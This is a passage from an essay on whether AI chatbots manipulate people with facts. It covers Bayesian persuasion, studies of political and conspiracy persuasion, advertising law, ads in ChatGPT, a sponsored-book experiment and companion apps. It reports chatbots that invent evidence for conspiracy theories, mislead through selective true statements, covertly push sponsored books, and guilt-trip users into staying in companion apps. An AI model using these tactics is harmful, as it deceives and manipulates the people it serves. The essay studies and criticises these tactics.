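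Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation settles the matter for certain, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. Suppose the culprit left a print from a popular brand of shoe. Every guilty defendant owns a pair, and so do three in seven of the innocent ones. The prosecutor checks for the shoes and doesn't order a DNA test. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

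| | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the shoes | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Doesn't own the shoes | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The verdicts are right for the 30 guilty people convicted and the 40 innocent people acquitted, which makes 70%. A judge who acquitted everyone without an investigation would also be right 70% of the time. The investigation only replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

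Three in seven is the best proportion for the prosecutor. If fewer innocent people owned the shoes, there would be fewer convictions. If more did, owning them would no longer bring the chance of guilt up to 50%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

The example depends on some strong assumptions. The judge and the prosecutor agree on the 30%. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why, and revises the 30% by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The prosecutor can't hide or alter the result, and there is no defence lawyer to order the DNA test. The judge also regards convicting an innocent person as no worse than freeing a guilty one, and convicts when the evidence is exactly balanced. Demanding stronger proof is a good defence against selected evidence. If the judge required a 90% chance of guilt, the prosecutor could get at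 most about 33 convictions, only three of them of innocent people.

A chatbot running version B differs from the prosecutor because it leaves out facts it already has. In theory this needn't matter if the listener is fully rational, because such a listener treats silence as a sign of bad news. Kamenica (2019) describes an equivalent model in which the persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and then reveals only what suits, as long as listeners can verify whatever is revealed. But a fully rational listener also understands the speaker's strategy, as Little (2023) explains in a review of such models, and few parents know what a vaccine chatbot has left out. Tadepalli applies the model to persuasive AI in the post *Bayesian persuasion* and adds that it would usually be impossible in practice even to list the possible states of the world that the listener should consider.

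The prosecutor would not count as manipulative under most of the definitions in the last section, although Kamenica and Gentzkow write of "manipulating" the judge's action. The judge believes nothing false, reasons perfectly and knows what the prosecutor wants. Klenk's account is the likely exception, because the prosecutor chose the shoe test for its effect on the verdict and not for what it would reveal. The example therefore doesn't show that people can manipulate with facts, but it does undermine the main reason for thinking that facts are always fair, which is that they leave the listener better informed. Selected evidence can also harm people outside the conversation, in this case the 30 innocent defendants.

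The prosecutor can change how the judge's belief in guilt is spread across cases but cannot raise it on average. The belief ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, which still averages 30%. Chatbots, however, can raise real people's average belief in a claim.

### Facts persuade, and accuracy suffers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. The study covered 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. In each conversation, the model argued for one political position. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

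In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote, and between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Some came from the psychology of persuasion, such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

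The team also compared other ways to make a model more persuasive. They used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
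| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when the later training was the same |
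| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 | No figure |

Tailoring, which many people fear most about AI persuasion, made the least difference of the changes that reliably worked. Claim density made a large difference, accounting for 44% of the variation in effect across all the conditions. Each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models much more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about six claims and 16% across all conditions.

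The false claims may be a side effect of saying more, since a model pushed to produce more facts presumably starts to run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, the researchers also found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims.

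Picking the most persuasive draft is close to what the imaginary sales company in the last section did. A second model scored each draft by how much it was likely to change the person's mind, and truth was not part of the score. Klenk's verdict on the company would therefore also apply to a political campaign that used this method.

### Voters who knew what the chatbot wanted

People might be more careful if they knew that a chatbot was partisan. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots argued for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the chatbots were instructed to be respectful and fact-based.

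The persuasion still worked. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points. Knowing the persuader's aim evidently doesn't protect ordinary voters completely, though the Bayesian judge makes perfect use of that knowledge.

Facts mattered here too. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked with a chatbot that argued for him in the usual way, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues found no such difference in votes for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters* reports that removing the facts cut the persuasive effect in Poland by 78%.

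Although the chatbots were told to be factual, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents in all three countries.

### Listeners can't tell which claims are false

In their 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders by claim density and by how far each group moved opinion. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in how far they moved opinion (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

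With only 13 groups, the gap between those two numbers is not strong evidence on its own. Groups that make many claims may also differ in other ways, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Participants' impressions are more telling. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

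If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a chatbot should be about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Experiments with conspiracy theories have tested this prediction.

### Conspiracy theories, down and up

Psychologists used to doubt that evidence could do much to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because they thought people held these beliefs to meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) challenged this view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They had people discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterevidence, and belief in the theory fell. Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that the effects lasted many months and that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. "Evidence matters much more than we thought it did," Pennycook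 told MIT Sloan, provided it relates to what people actually believe. The researchers also warned that someone could use the technology to spread conspiracy theories.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

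The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o presented invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims.

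A listener who fully allowed for the chatbot's instructions, as the Bayesian judge would, might still be misled in a particular case, but wouldn't on average come to believe more strongly in theories that were mostly false. The participants didn't seem to make that allowance. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they learned more new information, than those who heard the case against it.

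In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the conspiracy, the share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against the conspiracy worked about as well as before. Part of the drop in persuasion came from conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the conspiracy at all, sometimes because it started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

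Belief still rose by 4.6 points, and true statements produced much of the effect. In the ordinary GPT-4o experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the rest. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could truthfully tell the chemtrail believer that governments have secretly tested substances on their own citizens, that officials denied it, and that some aircraft trails linger for hours, while leaving out that the trails are condensation.

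The chatbot is manipulating with facts, by nearly any definition that doesn't require pressure. It misrepresents the evidence as a whole and leaves the listener with a worse picture of the world. The listener also can't see what is missing, whereas the judge in the prosecutor's case knew that nobody had ordered the DNA test.

In the fourth experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro largely went along with their instructions and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions.

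### Reasons, or a pile of claims?

These results can be read as good news about people. They changed their minds more when the chatbot gave them evidence than when it withheld it. Stories and appeals to moral values, supposedly the best tools of persuasion, worked less well. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on awe of the machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Costello told Nautilus that a follow-up study didn't support the idea that AI persuades because people see it as free of human bias.

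The gloomier reading is that people treat the number of claims as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing the claims themselves. This would explain why accuracy makes so little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this explanation and two others. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Their data can't distinguish between the three.

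The conspiracy experiments give some evidence that people do more than count the claims they hear. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful hardly changed the average number of substantive claims per conversation, which was 12.6 before and 12.0 after. If people were only counting claims, the case for the conspiracy should have worked nearly as well as before, but it was less persuasive than that. The comparison is rough because these averages include the conversations that argued against the conspiracy. Very large changes of mind were also more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. And in the contest with human experts, AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans' over the following months. Faster fading might be expected if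 people had accepted AI's claims with less thought.

The most likely explanation is that people do reason about what a chatbot tells them, but take the individual claims on trust. A juror who reasons carefully from a forged document will reach the wrong verdict, and careful reasoning won't reveal the forgery. This kind of trust isn't foolish, since most people's knowledge of vaccines, history or the shape of the Earth comes from sources they have never checked. But it lets a persuader control what people conclude even when they reason carefully. The rule that facts make persuasion fair is therefore the wrong test, because listeners are protected mainly by the persuader's honesty rather than by having something to reason about.

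### Accuracy, balance and pace

If listeners can't check claims during a conversation, the duty to get them right falls mainly on whoever builds and runs the chatbot. The evidence suggests that this duty would do little to weaken honest persuasion, since arguments against conspiracy theories stayed about as effective when the chatbot was instructed to be truthful. But the instruction alone isn't enough, because the election chatbots were told to be factual and were still inaccurate, more so for one side than the other. A developer would have to check the model's claims, and should be wary of any training method that rewards changing minds without also rewarding accuracy.

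Accuracy alone doesn't prevent paltering. As David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* and the *Nature* studies, says in a release republished by AIhub, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that in a democracy, the better argument can win only if people have reliable information about many positions, which suggests a duty of balance.

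But requiring every persuader to be balanced would go too far, because it would abolish advocacy. Nobody expects a charity's fundraiser to argue against donating. It would be more reasonable to require advocates to say which side they are on, answer honestly when asked about the other side, and disclose any fact that would probably change the person's decision. Then the sponsor of version B could lead with the vaccine's benefits but couldn't hide a serious side effect that the parent would want to know about. A health agency that fears parents will overreact to a tiny risk can explain how tiny it is.

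Disclosing which side the chatbot is on is the easiest part of this duty and probably the least effective. The judge knew exactly what the prosecutor wanted and still gained nothing from the investigation, and the voters knew which side the chatbots were arguing for and still changed their views. In court, there is also a defence lawyer, who can order the DNA test. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a second source that argues the other side, but the person would have to make the effort to consult it.

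The case for a duty to slow down is weaker. In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 claims in around 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is far too fast for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. When they held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and its effect fell by roughly four points. But a textbook contains thousands of claims and nobody calls it manipulative, because readers can stop, look things up and come back. A chatbot could offer much of the same control by making a few claims at a time, giving its sources and leaving room for questions. It is unclear whether this would help people spot falsehoods. These changes would probably also make an honest vaccine chatbot less persuasive, whereas the instruction to be truthful mainly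 weakened the case for false beliefs.

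## Advertising as a comparison

A perfume advertisement doesn't list the perfume's drawbacks, and nobody expects it to. Most societies let companies persuade people with messages that leave out the other side and appeal to feelings. Version B of the vaccination conversation, with its true but selected facts, and version C, with its frightening story, both resemble things that advertisers have done for generations. Someone who wants to leave AI persuasion alone can therefore argue as follows:

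1. Society permits one-sided, emotional persuasion for commercial purposes.
2. Persuasion by AI doesn't differ from it in any morally relevant way.
3. So society should permit persuasion by AI on the same terms.

This is an argument from consistency. It wouldn't show that persuasion by AI is good, because societies sometimes permit things they shouldn't. But anyone who objects to version B from a chatbot, and not to the same facts in a television advertisement, would have to explain why. The words "on the same terms" also matter, because advertisers work under more rules than the first premise suggests.

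### Created desires

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons make crave silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash every morning. If the demons came from nowhere, we would have reason to applaud whoever supplied the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and making more goods only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he would be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thought that advertising put rich societies in this position. Producers help to create the wants they satisfy, so satisfying those wants is weak evidence that anyone is better off.

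Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that the conclusion doesn't follow. People learn from others to want nearly everything beyond food, shelter and sex. Novelists and teachers create the taste for novels, for example, but that doesn't make novels worthless. Hayek added that no single producer determines what people want, because each is only one influence among many. That is a good answer for a market with hundreds of advertisers, but a weaker one for a single assistant that a person consults about everything.

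Hayek's reply shows that a desire isn't suspect just because it came from outside, so later critics asked how advertisements produce desires. *Advertising and Behavior Control* (Arrington, 1982) defended even extravagant puffery, such as Revlon's advertising of a colour that supposedly came from "east of the sun". Arrington borrowed a test from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, they want to have it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal fails this test, but a man's sudden desire to look young after seeing a hair dye advertisement passes if he is content to have it. Arrington thought most advertised desires pass, and he took as evidence that people buy the same products again without regret.

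Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), answered that people also have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge. If an advertisement makes someone want a cola by playing on an unconscious wish to be young, that person can't weigh the wish as a reason, because they don't know it is moving them. Arrington had also argued that advertisers don't control buyers, because they don't bring about every condition that a purchase requires. Crisp thought this test for control was too strict. Under it, an evil genius who used mind control to make someone dance a jig would not count as controlling the dancer if he relied on a desire the dancer already had.

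Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, takes a position between them. He argues that manipulating someone's desires through advertising is wrong only if the person wouldn't accept how the desire came about. On this view, a runner who would be glad that a shoe advertisement had worked on her vanity hasn't been wronged. The view has a practical advantage over the others, because researchers can tell people how they were persuaded and see whether they stand by their choice.

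Crisp's objection is strongest against hidden techniques. Most adults know roughly what effect a perfume advertisement is meant to have on them, and they can turn the page. So the first premise is true of persuasion that people can recognise as advertising, but the debate gives much less support to unrecognised persuasion.

### What consumer law already forbids

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group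 would understand it.

Because the test covers omissions, true statements can be deceptive. A seller who praises a product's safety but leaves out a serious side effect may break the law without saying anything false, so the first premise doesn't protect every selective use of true statements.

Unfairness is a separate test, and a practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury is usually to people's money or health. Emotional distress alone doesn't normally count, but a small loss can if it affects a very large number of people.

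Puffery escapes these rules because it makes no claim that a reasonable person would rely on. "The best coffee in the world" is puffery, while "30% less caffeine" is a claim the seller must be able to support. The exemption depends on listeners knowing to discount the boast. If a chatbot asks someone about their tastes and then says "this is the best book for you", it sounds as if it has made a judgement, and the listener has little reason to discount it.

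The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also permits obvious exaggeration. It judges most practices by their effect on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the decisions only of a group vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the directive instead considers the effect on an average member of that group. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

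The directive also prohibits undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. This is close to accounts that treat manipulation as a form of pressure. The directive's blacklist bans some practices in all circumstances, such as posing as a consumer or telling customers that the trader's livelihood is at risk unless they buy.

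The first premise therefore needs rewording. Society permits one-sided, emotional commercial persuasion if it doesn't mislead people about anything important, exploit power over them or disguise who is selling.

### Ordinary advertising is weak

Advertisers may also have this freedom partly because most advertisements have very little effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some campaigns changed minds when they reached people long before election day, but those effects faded.

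Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The effects were small whatever the advertisement said, whoever paid for it and whoever saw it. On average, an advertisement changed how favourably people saw a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a 100-point scale.

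Commercial advertising isn't much stronger. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 brands of American consumer goods. Doubling television advertising would raise the median brand's sales by only about 1%. More than 80% of the brands were losing money on the last dollar they spent on advertising.

The average AI conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study shifted views by 9.4 points, far more than an advertisement does, but participants talked at length about policies on which many had no firm view. An advertisement lasts 30 seconds, and most Americans had already made up their minds about the candidates in 2016. The shift of almost four points among Trump supporters in Lin and colleagues' experiment is a fairer comparison, and is still several times larger than the effect of an advertisement.

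A society that tolerates a misleading impression because few people act on it has less reason to tolerate one that most people act on, though a stronger effect doesn't by itself make persuasion wrong.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and low-cost plans. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service covered 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

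OpenAI's main promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Each advertisement is labelled and appears separately from the answer. OpenAI chooses which to show by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements, so someone who asks about recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Users can turn off personalisation, and advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation.

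OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) go further than consumer law in some respects. They ban political advertisements and any advertisement that imitates ChatGPT's voice or appearance. They also keep advertisements out of conversations in which a user shows grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's system can often detect that a user is grieving, whereas a television advertiser can't know this about a particular viewer.

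OpenAI can also change its advertising rules. Its February announcement barred advertisements near regulated topics such as health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April the company stopped blocking advertisements by default near medical, legal and financial advice, while keeping them out of sensitive conversations. In August it still refused advertisements for legal services, but by November it accepted them from licensed American professionals.

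The same article describes a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking. ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial prompts that SE Ranking classed as healthcare, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differed. The result also doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its rules, because a commercial healthcare prompt may be a question about buying a dental plan rather than part of a conversation about a sick child.

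In September, OpenAI started testing sponsored agents in ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, explains that a user who clicks on an advertisement can choose to talk with an agent that the business sponsors. The conversation is labelled, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the chat where the advertisement appeared. The argument from advertising fits a labelled box beside an answer well. A sponsored agent is more like a salesperson than a billboard, and an assistant that slipped paid recommendations into its own answers would be different from both.

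### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much these arrangements matter. Its 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, some using an ordinary search page and others talking with one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

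| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

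The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

Chatting by itself made little difference, but there was a large jump when the researchers told the model to sell. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had produced real conviction. Another possibility is that most of the books were good enough that it didn't matter much which one people got, since the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books.

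The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, which is close to the test that Aylsworth's view calls for. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, so roughly one in seven of the people who had wanted their book no longer did. The share hardly changed in the search group. By Aylsworth's standard, the chatbot wronged a minority of its customers, though some of them may have changed their minds because the researchers described the study as being about manipulation.

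The choice of a free novel is easy to influence, and the experiment covered only one session. Its results may still understate what a real advertiser could do, because an advertiser would promote each book to the people most likely to enjoy it.

### Billboard, salesperson or adviser

The second premise is that AI persuasion does not differ from ordinary advertising in any morally relevant way. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that people know a billboard or a used-car salesman is trying to sell them something, and can walk away. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked with the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Giving advertisers so much freedom is justified because people can discount their claims, but people can't do that if they don't recognise the advertiser.

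The share of people who chose a sponsored book was only slightly lower with labels (55.5%) than without them (61.2%), and the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the people who received a warning and saw the labels followed the chatbot's advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label which books were sponsored but did not come to see the chatbot's arguments as salesmanship.

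Separating advertisements from advice looks more promising. A reader can ignore an advertisement in a box at the side of the page and still use the answer. When the same model both compares the books and promotes some of them, the reader has no unbiased answer to use. The models in the experiment promoted sponsored books partly by adding caveats about rival books or describing them in a flat sentence or two, and these two practices were the best predictors of a sale. The models rarely made up facts, so an advertising regulator who checked every claim about the sponsored book would miss most of the ways they influenced readers.

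OpenAI says that it doesn't let advertisements affect its model's answers. That promise is very valuable if OpenAI keeps it, but outsiders can't easily check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if the company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. Only an audit of the model's instructions and training could confirm that OpenAI is keeping its promise.

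A chatbot can adapt its pitch to a customer's replies, as a salesperson can but a television advertisement can't. A good salesperson listens to a customer's doubts and answers them, and people often find this helpful. It also makes a pitch harder to resist, which is one reason the law gives people time to reconsider. American buyers can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days, and Europeans have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made at home or online. If a chatbot sells the way a salesperson does, it would be consistent to apply the same rules to it.

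The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about an individual makes persuasion more effective. Tailoring made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. In the book experiment, the models linked sponsored books to a reader's stated tastes far more often than they did other books, and readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. But the models decided when to personalise, so this may be because readers who were easier to persuade gave them more information to use. Current targeting can also be crude. SE Ranking found that 14.35% of the advertisements it saw in ChatGPT were no closer to the user's prompt than to a random one.

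Personal information about someone matters more when it reveals a weakness. Lachman imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, poor sleep and money trouble after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has enough information to pick the argument that will work on her. It hardly matters whether an average consumer would have resisted that argument, because the chatbot wrote it for her. Journalists, competitors and regulators also won't come across it, though they might come across a misleading poster.

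The nurse's case also shows why trust is the most important of these differences, since she asked for advice. People accept that a car dealer favours the dealer's own cars, but they would be outraged to learn that their doctor took a secret payment for each prescription, even if everything the doctor said about the drug was true. The payment would give the doctor a reason to compromise the judgement the patient came for. An assistant that presents itself as working for the user is closer to the doctor than to the dealer, so advertising is the wrong comparison for sponsored advice.

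None of these features is unique to AI. Paid influencers can be hard to recognise as advertisers, direct marketers know a lot about individuals, and some financial advisers earn commission. But people usually expect stricter rules for commerce with such features than for billboards. The argument from advertising therefore supports allowing ChatGPT's labelled boxes under roughly the same rules as other online advertisements, and sponsored agents under the rules that apply to salespeople. It does not support selling influence over an assistant's own advice.

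### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Some companies use their chatbots to sell the chatbots themselves. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. For each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

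In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to imply that the companion would suffer, hint at something the user would miss, or describe physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently be built without them.

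The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. When Jessie simply wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When Jessie said "I exist solely for you" and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

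Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other tactics produced. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. Guilt didn't explain it either, perhaps because they had met the companion only fifteen minutes earlier. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

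Most definitions of manipulation cover at least some of these farewells. A companion app that begs the user to stay exploits good manners and gives no real reason to stay, because closing an app doesn't hurt it. The most effective tactic, the curiosity hint, was also the one people minded least. Only 4.1% of replies to it were negative, compared with 32.6% of replies to the companion that grabbed the user's arm. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how effective a manipulative tactic is.

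Ordinary commerce uses similar tactics, such as making people click a button that reads "No, I like paying full price". The harm from one farewell is also tiny, and an extra minute of someone's time would probably not count as substantial injury under the American unfairness test. The effect on a lonely person who says goodbye to the same companion every night is more worrying than the effect on the average user. Such a person has far more reason to feel guilty than a stranger to Jessie had, and the experiment can't show how they would respond. European law suits the case better because it takes account of vulnerable groups and undue influence. A companion's plea also closely resembles the blacklisted claim that a trader's livelihood depends on the sale, though that rule applies only to purchases, not to time.

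### When the seller talks to the parent

Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer sponsors the conversation with the undecided parent. Advertising law can then settle version D, in which the company's bot poses as another parent, without any theory of manipulation. The European blacklist forbids traders from posing as consumers. In the United States, the bot's pose would very likely count as deception too, because a parent would give more weight to another mother's experience than to a seller's.

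Medicines also have stricter rules than perfume. American regulators require advertisements for prescription medicines to balance the benefits with the risks, so a version B that left out important side effects would break the rules even on television. The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, except for industry vaccination campaigns that national authorities have approved. The argument from advertising therefore doesn't justify letting the seller choose facts freely, because version B could be one-sided in its emphasis but would have to be open about the risks.

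The setting matters as much as the words. If the parent clicks on a labelled advertisement and chooses to talk with the company's agent, anyone would expect the agent to make a favourable case for the vaccine. If the parent asks a general assistant whether to vaccinate and gets the same sentences because the company paid for them, the assistant has betrayed the parent's trust, even if vaccination is the right choice, as it usually is. The book experiment suggests that labelling the paid sentences wouldn't be enough to fix this.

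Version C is acceptable in many television advertisements, which tell everyone the same young mother's story. A chatbot could wait to tell that story until the parent mentions a sister who died of cancer. The story would be just as true, but the company would be using a private grief to make a sale, and the parent would have no way of knowing that other people heard a different pitch. In this case, the comparison with advertising justifies telling the story but not choosing when to tell it.

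Under OpenAI's current advertising rules, a vaccine manufacturer might get permission to run advertisements telling parents about HPV, but a public health agency could not. The rules don't list vaccines among the health products that approved American advertisers may promote, but they allow disease-awareness campaigns case by case. They bar all advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements.

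## Teaching and public-health messaging as comparisons

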